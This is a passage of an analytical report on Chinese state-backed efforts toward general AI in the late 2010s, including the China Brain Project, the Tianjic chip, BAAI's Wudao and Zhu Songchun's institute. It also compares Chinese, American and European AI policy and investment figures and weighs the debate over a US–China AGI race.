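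The counts are also a poor measure of quality. CSET used citations and journal rankings to decide which papers to follow up, and its analysts judged that the research had real depth. They concede that outsiders cannot reproduce the expert decisions about which papers to include. The project surveys and CSET's study are both weakest on the work that led to today's general-purpose systems, because the surveys left out most deep learning research and CSET included large language models but did not focus on them.

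Intent is the hardest thing to infer. A researcher who writes about machine memory may want to build an AGI, improve a translation app or finish a doctorate, and the paper often looks the same in each case. The project surveys are better evidence of intent because they recorded stated goals, but people choose which goals to state. Only three of the 72 projects in 2020 had profit as a stated goal, although 45 were at companies.

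## State-backed institutes that aimed at general intelligence

A few publicly funded Chinese institutes stated outright that they wanted to build general AI. They include a computing centre at Tsinghua University, several groups in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two institutes that the city of Beijing backed in 2018 and 2020. Many of their scientists thought that deep learning on ever larger data sets would not produce general intelligence.

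### The argument for copying the brain

CSET points out that all neural networks are "brain-inspired" in a loose sense, because the idea of linked neurons comes from biology. A program that imitates a mental skill, such as recalling things by association, may also get the label, whatever its method. In the strict sense, researchers build mathematical models of what brain cells do and run them on computers.

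Chinese supporters set out their reasons in a group of papers in 2016. Pu Muming, who ran the Academy's Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai, wrote one of them with Xu Bo and Tan Tieniu. In CSET's translation, they complained that existing AI "lacks generalizability", because a skill learned for one task does not carry over easily to another. That November, Pu and other colleagues criticised machine learning for relying on brute force, since people had to label large amounts of data so that a program could tune a huge number of parameters. A brain handles many tasks on about 25 watts, and they expected systems modelled on it to show stronger intelligence with less training data. Their stated goal was a general AI that could multitask, learn and adapt by itself.

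They also thought China had a better starting position in this field. The Academy's 2012 brain-mapping pilot came before similar American, European and Japanese projects. Hannas and Chang (2021) add in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* that China had a near monopoly on laboratory monkeys, which most researchers in the field consider essential.

Nobody knew enough about brains to copy one. By 2020, scientists had complete wiring diagrams for a roundworm with 302 neurons and for about 25,000 neurons of a fly's brain, while a human brain has some 86 billion neurons. Pu and his colleagues admitted an "enormous gap in our knowledge" of brain circuits at the intermediate scale, and expected the mapping to take up to two decades. On that timetable, the knowledge their approach needed might not be available until the mid-2030s.

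Their criticism of deep learning was fair in 2016, when its successes were narrow, but they underestimated what it could do with more data. In 2020, GPT-3 performed many language tasks after seeing only a few examples of each, without any detailed model of a brain. Their point about energy has held up better, because large models still use far more power than a brain.

### The China Brain Project

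The China Brain Project was meant to turn these ideas into a national programme. Its planners called the structure "one body, two wings". The body was basic research into how the brain produces thought. One wing was the diagnosis and treatment of brain disease, and the other was brain-inspired computing, including links between brains and computers. CSET cites a description of the project as having "prioritized brain-inspired AI over other approaches", presumably other approaches to AI. In the Society for Neuroscience's *Q&A*, Pu called the basic research the "central pillar".

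The government approved the 15-year project in March 2016. Three months later, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Brain Project to Launch Soon* (2016) reported Pu as saying it would start soon. The science ministry did not invite applications until September 2021, when it offered more than 3.1 billion yuan for work on 59 topics. Normile (2022), in *China's big brain project is finally gathering steam*, put the project's budget at US$746 million. The University of Tsukuba's *Journal Club (September 21, 2022)* (2022) gives this sum as 5 billion yuan and says it covers only the five-year plan then under way.

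The China Brain Project had not yet made its main grants in 2017 or 2020, although both AGI project surveys listed it as active. Local governments and the Academy were paying for brain research in the meantime. The Chinese Institute for Brain Research opened in Beijing in March 2018, and the city provided 180 million yuan (US$29 million) for its first five or six research groups, according to Scientific American's *Beijing Launches Pioneering Brain Science Center*. Luo Minmin, one of the institute's directors, expected it to need 400 million yuan a year eventually and hoped to get much of that from the national project.

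In 2018, Pu's centre set up a "Brain Intelligence Innovation Park" in Shanghai with a budget of US$1.5 billion. City officials later said US$2.85 billion would be spent on a second phase by the end of 2022, nearly four times the national project's five-year budget. The park was also meant to turn research into products, so the money probably covered buildings and industrial investment as well as science.

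The results so far are mostly in neuroscience and medicine. The Jamestown Foundation's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC’s AI Push* describes Beinao-1, a brain-computer chip that the Beijing institute developed with a company the city set up. Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* reports on a project to map the brains of monkeys and, eventually, people. Such maps might one day help AI designers, but neither project has produced a general AI system.

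### The science foundation and the Academy of Sciences

The National Natural Science Foundation moved much faster. On 2 August 2017, less than two weeks after the release of the 2017 Plan, it invited proposals for 25 AI projects. The first part of the call covered how people process information, how to build computers that reflect the structure of the brain, and how to test machine intelligence. Another part covered manufacturing, including how to predict and correct faults in factories.

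Hannas and Chang are generous in describing most of the 25 projects as brain-related. Of the ten research areas they list, only two mention the brain or brain-like methods, a third covers hybrids of human and machine intelligence, and none mentions general AI. The others include reading Chinese text, planning complex tasks and designing chips, which conventional AI researchers were also working on.

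The foundation's grants for this kind of work were small. Using incomplete data, Hannas and colleagues found 31 grants for brain-inspired AI in 2018, worth US$2.5 million in total, and 19 in 2019, worth US$2.0 million. The grants averaged roughly US$80,000 in 2018 and US$105,000 in 2019, although local bodies typically added their own money.

The Academy of Sciences committed more, with a budget of 600 million yuan (US$84 million) over ten years for its 2012 brain-mapping programme. In 2015 it expanded the programme to include brain-inspired AI. The scientists wanted to find out how groups of nerve cells in different brain regions work together in perception, memory, emotion and decisions. They also planned to study the neural basis of self-awareness.

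In the same year the Academy's Institute of Automation opened its Research Center for Brain-inspired Intelligence, with groups for modelling the brain, processing information and building robots. Another team at the institute published an atlas in 2016 that divides the human brain into 246 regions and shows how they connect. The atlas is useful to neuroscientists but far too coarse to serve as a blueprint for a machine. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute, an American brain research centre, told CSET in July 2020 that the Academy's programme had so far "netted only modest new scientific insights".

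### How the Tianjic chip works

The best-known result of Chinese brain-inspired AI was the Tianjic chip, designed by Shi Luping's team at Tsinghua University. *Nature* put it on the cover in August 2019. Pei, Deng and colleagues (2019) argued in *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture* that computer scientists and neuroscientists were both working towards AGI but on incompatible hardware. The team wanted one chip that could run both fields' neural networks.

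In an ordinary artificial neural network, each neuron does a calculation of this form:

y = f(Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b)

It multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and a constant b, and applies a function f to get the output y. The inputs and outputs are numbers with many possible values.

A spiking neural network is closer to biology. Its neurons send each other brief pulses, so an input is either 1 (a spike) or 0 (no spike), and each neuron keeps a running total over time. In simplified form:

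V(t) = V(t−1) + Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ(t) − leak

Here V is the running total, called the membrane potential, and sᵢ(t) is 1 if a spike arrives on connection i at time t. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and V resets.

Each of the chip's cores has parts named after those of a nerve cell. The axon receives inputs, the synapses store weights, the dendrite calculates a weighted sum and the soma produces the output. Both kinds of network need a weighted sum, so they use the same synapses and dendrite. Engineers set the axon and soma separately, so a core can take in numbers and send out spikes, or the reverse, to convert signals between the two kinds of network. They cannot change these settings while a program is running.

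The cores also share one message format. A message from an ordinary neuron carries an 8-bit number, while a message from a spiking neuron carries no number because its arrival alone signals the spike. Because of all this sharing, the combined design needed only about 3% more area than a chip for one kind of network. The circuits that Pei and colleagues describe are digital, although Hannas and colleagues call the chip partly analog. The word "hybrid" in Pei and colleagues' title refers to the mixture of networks.

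The Tianjic chip measures 3.8 by 3.8 millimetres and has 156 cores, with about 40,000 neurons and 10 million synapses. In tests on several types of network, it processed 1.6 to about 100 times as much data per second as a graphics processor and was 12 to about 10,000 times as energy-efficient. The biggest efficiency gain was for spiking networks, which graphics processors are not designed to run. Tianjic gets much of its speed from storing the weights next to the circuits that use them, but this limits the size of the network it can hold. Even Tencent's game-playing program, with 17 million parameters, would have needed more than one chip.

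One experiment tested whether mixing the two kinds of network helped. A purely spiking network reached 84.98% accuracy on a recognition task. Some of its neurons had too many inputs for one core, so several cores shared the sum and lost precision when they passed on their partial results as spikes. When the researchers switched some cores to send ordinary numbers instead, accuracy rose to 96.48%, with the same number of cores and almost the same power. The gain was over a purely spiking network, so it does not show that adding spikes improves an ordinary one.

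### The self-driving bicycle

For a public demonstration, the team put one Tianjic chip on a riderless bicycle with a camera, a microphone, a gyroscope, a speedometer and motors. The bicycle followed a running instructor along an S-shaped route, steered around an obstacle, rode over a speed bump and obeyed spoken commands such as "left" and "speed up". Five networks ran at the same time:

| Network | Kind | Job |
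|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Ordinary | Find people and obstacles in the camera picture |
| Continuous attractor network | Modelled on neuroscience | Track the person being followed |
| Voice network | Spiking | Recognise commands |
| Multilayer perceptron | Ordinary | Balance and steer |
| Neural state machine | Spiking | Decide what the bicycle should do next |

The bicycle was further from general intelligence than it looked. The team trained the first four networks before the road test and fixed their weights on the chip, so the bicycle learned nothing while riding. The balance network had learned by imitating several well-tuned conventional controllers, so engineers already knew how to balance the bicycle without AI. The decision network could choose among only five states: carrying out a voice command, looking for a person, following the person, starting to avoid an obstacle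 and waiting to finish avoiding it. A general system would have to cope with situations its designers had not listed.

Pei and colleagues did not claim to have built such a system. They presented the bicycle as a platform that could later be used to study generalisation, robustness and autonomous learning, for example by adding new road conditions, weather or languages. Lei Deng, one of the lead researchers, told UC Santa Barbara (2021) that the chip "can do some of both types of AI", which describes the achievement better than the paper's title does.

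The title did not hurt the team in China. Members of the two national academies voted the chip one of the country's ten main scientific advances of 2019, under a name that included "Artificial General Intelligence", according to Tsinghua University's *“Tianjic Chip” named Top 10 Science and Technology Progress News of China*. China's scientific establishment was evidently comfortable with the term by then, although Synced's *Nature Cover Story* (2019) noted that many AI experts still thought human-like AGI a "far-fetched dream".

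In October 2020, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2020) followed the chip with work on software for brain-inspired computers, and the team has sold its technology through a company, Lynxi. Zhejiang University and the provincial Zhejiang Laboratory built a bigger machine in 2020, linking 792 chips into a computer with about 120 million spiking neurons. That is roughly as many neurons as a mouse has, but the machine could not copy a mouse brain's wiring because nobody had fully mapped it. Qu, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field and found its hardware and software still fragmented. China's large general models came from separate work, whose developers trained them on graphics processors and similar chips, such as Huawei's Ascend.

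### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence opened in 2018 with support from the city and the science ministry. Huang Tiejun of Peking University led it. Xu Bo, Tang Jie and Liu Jia also had senior roles, and Hannas and colleagues describe all three as strong proponents of AGI. The academy planned to combine neuroscience, cognitive science and computing to work toward "strong artificial intelligence" and "super-brain" systems. Its early work included the Beijing AI Principles and a series of simulation platforms.

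Its most prominent product, however, was Wudao 2.0, a 2021 model for text and images that Hannas and colleagues compare to GPT-3. It was a large network trained on a great deal of data, the approach that supporters of brain-inspired AI had hoped to replace.

The Institute of Automation did something similar in the same year with Zidong Taichu, a model with 100 billion parameters that handled images, text and sound and ran on Huawei's hardware. Wang Jinqiao, a researcher at the institute, credited GPT-3 with opening the way "from dedicated intelligence to general intelligence". Gao Wen, who ran Pengcheng Laboratory, doubted that conventional methods would lead to general AI, but his laboratory worked with Baidu and Huawei on their large language models.

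Wudao has the clearest link to later Chinese general models. Tang Jie, who led the project, co-founded Zhipu, a company that grew out of Tsinghua and became one of China's main developers of large language models. Wudao contributed experience in training large models to this later work, rather than a theory of the brain. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models had separate origins, outside the state institutes.

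The academy's stated interest in general intelligence may have helped it respond quickly to GPT-3. It is hard to be sure, because Alibaba, which had shown much less interest in AGI, announced a trillion-parameter model in the same month as the academy's Wudao 2.0.

### Zhu Songchun and "small data, big task"

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020, was the most explicit about pursuing general intelligence. Its founder, Zhu Songchun, was a computer vision scientist who had returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles. The science ministry and the city of Beijing backed the institute, which planned to hire a thousand researchers. It aimed to produce a "grand unified theory" of intelligence and a "general intelligent agent". Hannas and colleagues identify it as the first state AI institute in China with AGI in its name.

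Zhu described ordinary deep learning as "big data, small task". A face-recognition program, for instance, may need millions of pictures to learn one skill. He proposed "small data, big task", in which a single system with common sense would learn many tasks from few examples. In a 2017 essay he compared the first approach to a parrot, which repeats what it has heard often enough, and the second to a crow. Some wild crows have worked out, without millions of labelled examples, that they can drop nuts on a road for cars to crack, and that it is safer to collect them when the traffic stops at a red light.

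In 2020 Zhu and several colleagues named five kinds of knowledge that a machine would need to behave more like the crow: what objects are for, how they behave physically, what other agents intend, what causes what, and which outcomes are worth having. Their theory describes the mind more than the brain and does not depend on mapping neurons.

Official support grew after the late 2010s. According to CSET, the institute began hosting China's only national key laboratory for general AI in October 2022. This is much firmer evidence of a state commitment to general AI than the phrase in the 2017 Plan, but it came five years later.

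The institute's best-known creation is Tong Tong, a simulated girl in a virtual home. The institute first showed Tong Tong publicly in January 2024 and compared her abilities to those of a child of three or four. The comparison is hard to assess because the institute chose the demonstrations itself and a simulated home is much simpler than a real one.

Large language models have weakened Zhu's contrast between the two approaches. They need enormous amounts of data, as he said, but a single model can do many different tasks, which "big data, small task" did not allow for. Zhu still has a point about efficiency, because a child learns to speak from far less language than these models need. But his institute has not yet shown that a system built on small data can do as wide a range of tasks, and none of China's widely used general models came from it.

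## How China was compared with the United States and Europe

In 2018 hardly any government had a policy on AGI. Everitt, Lea and Hutter wrote in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), "It could be said that public policy on AGI does not exist." They found that governments' AI policies mostly consisted of financial incentives, such as grants and tax concessions, and early work on ethical, legal and social questions. These policies seldom treated AGI separately from AI as a whole. The review gave the 2017 Plan only a few sentences and did not discuss the Plan's line about general AI, so it cannot show what that line meant.

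*Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues based on a 2018 meeting of AI safety researchers and policy specialists, listed nine countries with national AI strategies, including China, France, India and Japan. Most of the strategies did not name AGI as a goal. In the United States, JASON, a group of scientific advisers, had concluded in a 2017 study for the Defense Department that it was too early to say what the government should do about AGI.

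If China had no AGI policy in these years, it was in the same position as nearly everyone else. According to RAND Europe (2025), AGI has since moved "from speculation to the centre of political and strategic debate".

| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Lead the world in AI by 2030 | Keep its lead in AI | Lead in "cutting-edge, ethical and secure AI" |
| Who led | State Council, ministries and cities on policy; internet companies on products | Companies, with federal research agencies and the Pentagon | The Commission and member states on policy; universities on research |
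| Public money | Probably a few billion dollars for research in 2018, if AI is broadly defined | About US$1 billion civilian and US$4 billion military, planned for fiscal 2020 | €1.5 billion from the Commission for 2018–2020, plus national spending |
| Private money for AI start-ups, 2017–18 | US$13.5 billion | US$16.9 billion | US$2.8 billion |
| Rules | Ethical principles in 2019; first AI laws due by 2025 | No general federal AI law | Data protection law, in force from 2018 |
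| Explicit AGI work | A few institutes and companies, mostly small or late | OpenAI and many smaller projects | DeepMind, under American ownership |

### American policy and OpenAI

The Obama administration published three reports on AI in late 2016. One of them, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, discussed general AI directly. The White House committee that produced it agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and thought long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on policy at the time.

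A second report listed "general-purpose artificial intelligence" among its priorities for federally funded research. It described general AI as a system with the flexibility of human intelligence across many kinds of thinking. It said most researchers expected this to take decades and called for a sustained research effort. The report was probably the American research plan that Tan Tieniu mentioned to Chinese legislators in 2018.

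The passage helps test arguments about the 2017 Plan. It is longer and clearer than the Chinese line about general AI, and it plainly refers to human-level ability, yet hardly anyone says that the Obama administration was racing to build AGI. Its heading and text also use "general-purpose AI" and "general AI" for the same thing, so the ambiguity that makes the Chinese term hard to translate existed in English too.

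Duettmann and colleagues thought the three reports did not amount to a national strategy. In 2018 Trump administration officials, who said they were "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts", set up a committee on AI and promised to leave scientists and companies alone. In February 2019 Trump signed an executive order launching the American AI Initiative. It directed federal agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets, open up data and computing resources, work on technical standards and train more people. The order provided no new money and did not mention AGI.

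GlobalData, a market research firm, said the United States had no federal policy agenda on AI until this order (AIwire, 2019). Washington did have a research plan from 2016, but nothing as broad as China's 2017 Plan.

Private organizations ran the American effort to build AGI. OpenAI started in San Francisco in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory whose declared purpose was safe AGI. In July 2019 Microsoft invested US$1 billion in it and became its exclusive supplier of cloud computing. The two companies said they would build computing systems for developing AGI. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided.

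Microsoft's US$1 billion investment was more than seven times what the Chinese science ministry offered for the AI megaproject's 2018 tasks, which covered much more than AGI. Both sums were meant to last several years. Microsoft's investment was partly commercial, because the company expected to sell products based on the research. There is no reliable record of a Chinese company or ministry committing a comparable sum to AGI by name before 2020.

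### Europe's strategy and the Human Brain Project

When Everitt and colleagues were writing, the EU and its industry partners had committed over €3 billion to AI and robotics research, but the EU still lacked the overall strategy that many people had demanded. The European Commission published one in April 2018. The Commission wanted public and private investment in AI to total at least €20 billion by the end of 2020, and more than €20 billion a year over the following decade. Its own share for 2018 to 2020 was €1.5 billion.

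As with the large Chinese fund announcements, most of the €20 billion was money that the Commission hoped others would spend. The strategy's other two aims were to prepare for social and economic change and to set up an ethical and legal framework, and it did not aim to build AGI.

The Human Brain Project, which the EU launched in 2013, was the nearest thing to public AGI research in Europe. It had a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Its first director, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, hoped to simulate a whole human brain, but nobody had done so by the time the project ended in 2023. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against the project's direction and management. The organisers then changed its leadership and shifted its focus more towards shared databases, software and computing. Its teams also built two large brain-inspired computers, in Manchester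 and Heidelberg.

In a 2017 book that Ding translates, Tencent's research institute and a think tank under the industry ministry called the project the world's most important in human brain research. They presented the United States as defending its lead and China as moving from "running after" others to "setting the pace".

The Human Brain Project had the same weakness as the China Brain Project as a route to AGI, but its funding was several years ahead. Anyone who counts China's brain research as a state AGI programme should also count Europe's, as Baum did in his 2017 survey. He named the Human Brain Project, DeepMind and OpenAI as the three largest AGI projects in the world.

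### Where to count DeepMind

DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 to build general AI. Google bought it in 2014, and most of its researchers stayed in London. *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot, 2019), a scorecard from the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, gives the price as US$500 million. DeepMind lost about £470 million in 2018, over four times the megaproject's 2018 offer. It could afford the loss because of its American parent.

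China had neither of the world's two leading AGI laboratories in 2018. The United States had both if DeepMind counts as American, but Europe had one if DeepMind counts as British. Policymakers interested in where the skills were might count it as British, while those interested in who could decide what happened to an AGI might count it as American.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* reports that British companies received 55% of all private equity investment in EU AI start-ups between 2011 and mid-2018. Britain left the EU in January 2020, so late-2010s comparisons that put Europe third would look considerably worse for the remaining EU.

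### Ding's index of AI potential

In March 2018 Ding published the AI Potential Index, an attempt to turn scattered figures into one number. He named four things that drive AI development, found measures for each, and expressed a country's figure as a percentage of the world total. The index is the plain average of the four:

Index = (hardware + data + research + commerce) / 4

A country with all the world's AI capability would score 100.

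| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production (2015); funding for makers of reprogrammable chips (2017) | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users (2016) | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference (2015) | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commerce | AI companies (2017); investment in them (2012–16); start-up funding (2017) | 25.9 | 41.1 |
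| **Index** | Average of the four | **17** | **33** |

China scored about half as high as the United States on Ding's index. Ding did not calculate a score for Europe. He called the index a first estimate and asked readers to pay more attention to the relative sizes of the scores than to the exact numbers.

He also used it to test a popular argument, put forward by Baidu's chief operating officer Qi Lu among others, that China's data would make up for its other weaknesses. China led by 14.5 points on data and trailed by 76.1 points on the other three drivers combined. Data would therefore have to count 76.1 / 14.5, or about 5.2 times as much as each of the others, for the two countries to draw level. (Ding says "over four times", which is right but understates his own result.)

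The result depends on some rough substitutes. Ding could not find comparable figures for each country's share of the world's data, so he counted phone users instead. Phones produce a lot of data about shopping and travel, which is useful for Chinese companies' main products. But the number of phone users is a poor guide to who could train a general language model, because such models learn mostly from text, much of it in English.

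The commercial figure is also unstable. China's share of investment was 6.6% for 2012 to 2016, and its share of start-up funding was 48% in 2017. Without the 2017 figure, China's index falls from 17 to about 14, while the American index hardly changes.

### The Center for Data Innovation's scorecard

Castro and colleagues published a much more detailed comparison in August 2019. They chose 30 indicators in six categories and gave each a weight of between two and five points, based on their own view of its importance. For most indicators they divided the points in proportion to each region's share of the three-way total:

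points = weight × region's figure / sum of the three figures

For example, China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, the United States 116 and the EU 92. This indicator was worth two points, so China received 2 × 219 / 427, or about one point. When Castro and colleagues could not get suitable numbers, they ranked the regions and shared out the points by rank.

| Category | Points available | China | EU | United States |
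|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 15 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Research | 15 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Development of companies and patents | 25 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 14.9 |
| Adoption | 10 | 7.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Data | 25 | 11.6 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Hardware | 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| **Total** | 100 | **32.3** | **23.5** | **44.2** |
| **Total, adjusted for size of workforce** | 100 | **17.5** | **24.3** | **58.2** |

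China ranked second only because of its scores for adoption and data. In the other four categories combined, it scored 13.0, compared with 16.8 for the EU and 35.2 for the United States. Much of its advantage in adoption and data comes from its large population. The adoption score, for instance, is based on the number of workers in firms that use AI, which gave China 7.7 of the ten points. When Castro and colleagues compared percentages of firms instead, China got 4.7.

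Adjusting for the size of the workforce puts China last. The adjusted score is a better measure of how far AI had spread through an economy. The unadjusted score is more relevant to scientific breakthroughs, because a country trying to make one benefits from its total number of good researchers, whatever the size of its workforce.

The scorecard also includes five points for low regulatory barriers to using data. China came first, the United States second and the EU third. Someone who thought clear privacy rules helped companies in the long run might have reversed the order. Castro and colleagues wanted the EU to change its data rules, so this indicator reflects their policy views as well as the rules themselves.

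Some of the American lead comes from counts that begin long before China's AI boom, in 1960 for highly cited patents and 2000 for company acquisitions. More recent trends favoured China. The citation impact of its AI papers rose from 0.59 of the world average in 2009 to 0.94 in 2016, while the American figure stayed at about 1.8. Research by the Allen Institute for AI, an American laboratory, suggested that China would overtake the United States in the most-cited 10% of papers by 2020.

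Even simple counts differ a lot between the two studies. Castro and colleagues found 18,232 AI researchers in China and 28,536 in the United States, counting people with an AI paper or patent between 2007 and 2017. Ding used a Tencent count of people working at AI companies and elsewhere, which was more than twice as high for both countries. Both studies still found the United States clearly ahead, using largely different data.

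Both studies measured who could make and use AI products at the time, which was what most governments wanted to know. They were not designed to measure progress towards AGI. OpenAI had little more than a hundred employees in 2019, so including or excluding it would barely have changed the American score. Google's purchase of DeepMind would count as one of 526 American acquisitions.

### How one deal could change the ranking

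The most widely reported comparison was of funding. In 2018 newspapers and research firms reported that Chinese AI start-ups had raised more money than American ones. MIT Technology Review's *China's AI startups scored more funding than America's last year* cited figures from CB Insights, a firm that tracks start-ups, that China had received 48% of the US$15.2 billion invested worldwide in 2017 and the United States 38%. ATM Marketplace's *China edges out US in AI investment* (2018) reported a narrower Chinese lead, based on figures from the market research firm ABI Research.

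| Who counted | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABI Research | 2017 | US$4.9 billion | US$4.4 billion |
| CB Insights | 2017 | About US$7.3 billion | About US$5.8 billion |
| Castro and colleagues | 2017 | US$8.1 billion | US$6.2 billion |
| Castro and colleagues | 2018 | US$5.4 billion | US$10.7 billion |

China was slightly ahead of the United States by value, but ABI's US$4.9 billion for China came from 19 deals, compared with 155 American deals. The average Chinese deal was worth about US$258 million and the average American deal about US$28 million.

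A single investment could decide whether China or the United States ranked first in 2017. The OECD lists Toutiao, a Chinese app that chooses news stories for its users, as the AI start-up that received the most money that year, with one deal of US$3 billion. That is more than China's lead in any of the three counts for that year. Toutiao could reasonably be described as a media company that used AI, and excluding it for that reason would put the United States first in any count that had included it.

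The OECD estimated that China received 36% of the roughly US$16 billion invested in AI start-ups in 2017. Without the Toutiao deal, China's share would have been about 21%. China ranked third by number of deals in the OECD's data, with about 60, compared with about 800 in the United States and 350 in the EU.

A year later the United States had moved ahead by value. ABI Research's *China's AI Ambition Gets A Reality Check* (2019) put the American share at 52.3% for 2018, and GlobalData had the United States ahead by 46.3% to 32%. But Yicai Global's *China Made Up 75% of World's AI Funding In 2018* (2019) reports a Chinese state institute's finding that China received over US$31 billion in the first half of 2018, nearly three quarters of the world total. That is almost six times what Castro and colleagues found for the whole year, so the institute must have counted something much broader.

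Differences between databases may partly explain why Chinese investors seem to have made a few very large investments while Americans made many small ones. PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026), looking back with a different database, found 932 Chinese AI deals in 2017, worth US$11.5 billion. That is nearly fifty times as many deals as ABI found, and an average of only about US$12 million each. Different definitions of AI probably explain some of the gap. Small Chinese deals were also less likely to reach an American database soon after they happened, and the OECD warned that reporting delays might vary between countries.

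The investment totals would be a poor measure of investment in AGI even if they matched. Self-driving cars alone accounted for 23% of the OECD's worldwide total for 2017, and Toutiao's investors were funding a popular news app.

### State-led, market-led and rule-led

People often describe AI development as state-led in China, market-led in the United States and rules-led in Europe. This summarises what governments said fairly well. The Chinese government published the most comprehensive plan, American officials promised not to interfere, and EU officials talked the most about ethics and rights.

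The distinction between state and market was less clear in practice. Castro and colleagues mention that the city of Guangzhou gave the face-recognition company CloudWalk a US$301 million grant in 2017, over twice the value of the megaproject's 2018 call. But companies still led in practical AI and chose most of their own research. CSET's *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* warned that the surge of state money might distort the market. Many investors followed government funds into start-ups, which makes them hard to classify as either state or market actors.

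The American market received a lot of public money. The GlobalData analyst quoted by AIwire put "decades of federal research funding" first among the reasons for the country's lead. In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm funded by American taxpayers, had invested in at least ten AI companies. The Pentagon planned to spend more on AI research than Microsoft invested in OpenAI.

Europe had the strictest general rules. Its data protection law, which applied from May 2018, restricts decisions that computers make about people without human involvement, such as refusing a loan. Everitt and colleagues called this "experimental regulation". But the EU did not propose a law specifically about AI until 2021, and in the late 2010s its main AI policies were about funding research and catching up. China also had rules, including a national standard on collecting personal data. Ding thought the country's growing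 body of data protection law might weaken the common view that lax privacy protection gave Chinese companies an advantage.

Private laboratories led AGI research in the United States. Europe's most important AGI laboratory belonged to an American company, and Europe's largest related public project was in neuroscience. In China, the institutes most open about wanting general intelligence had state backing, but the companies that later built the country's most successful general models were mostly private.

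### The case for an AGI race

A race to AGI requires at least two competitors who want to get there first. People who believe that China was one of them can point to real rivalry in AI generally. Under the 2017 Plan, China was to overtake every other country by 2030. The political stakes were also high. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that AI could allow the Communist Party to offer the world "a national operating system" superior to today's dysfunctional democracies. If the Party hoped to do this, it would have had a reason to want the most capable AI it could get.

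A second argument, which depends less on evidence about China, is that if the first country to build AGI gained a lasting advantage over all the others, even a small chance of a Chinese programme would be a serious matter. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes this conclusion but lists people who have accepted it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both argued that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states did. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

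These statements all came much later than the 2017 Plan. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, senior American officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT and fitted it into their existing story of a race with China. In the late 2010s, people mostly talked about AI in general. Vladimir Putin's widely quoted remark of September 2017 was that whoever led in AI would lead the world. Castro and colleagues also described a race, but they meant one for market share, productivity and military strength.

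### The case against, and its blind spot

In a June 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the fullest case against the story that the United States and China were racing for global dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his main claim, that this story began as "a fiction" and in significant respects still is one. He argued that its stronger versions came almost exclusively from the West and did not match how people in China discussed AI. The AGI race that did exist was between companies, most of them American.

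In an article with Kristy Loke in The Wire China, he added that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current AI methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The two found no sign of a major state investment like the Manhattan Project, and pointed out that American companies used the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation and for access to copyrighted material.

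The companies would have had the same reasons to mention China if it really had been racing, so their motives do not show that they were wrong. The evidence about China in the late 2010s mostly supports the view that it was not racing. Researchers who looked for Chinese AGI work found institutes, papers and hopeful scientists, but no large national programme. DeepMind and OpenAI were the main competitors at the time, and both relied on American money.

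The Chinese and US governments both openly acknowledged the wider competition in AI, so "fiction" would be too strong a word for it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that some rivalry was inevitable.

He also admits that he could not see into China's defence sector. This is a serious gap, since a secret programme would most likely be there, and some army researchers did want more work on strong AI. A very large programme would still have been hard to hide. By one of Castro and colleagues' measures, China had only 977 top AI researchers in 2017, and their peers abroad would probably have noticed if several hundred of them had stopped publishing. But OpenAI's size shows that a serious attempt at AGI needed only about a hundred people in those years. China could have assembled a team of that size in secret, though nothing in the public record suggests that it did.

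Mistaken comparisons could affect how countries behaved. Everitt and colleagues cite a mathematical model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which competing teams take more risks when they know more about each other's progress, and they repeat advice to stop describing AGI as a winner-takes-all race. Duettmann and colleagues worry about a cycle in which experts on both sides slightly sensationalise their translations and each country then reacts to the other's exaggerations. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

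China had already reacted in this way to an American announcement about military technology. In 2014 the Pentagon presented its "Third Offset" strategy, which relied on new technology to preserve the American military advantage. Ding reports that Chinese defence analysts followed it closely and that China's military then changed its modernisation plans to invest more in AI.
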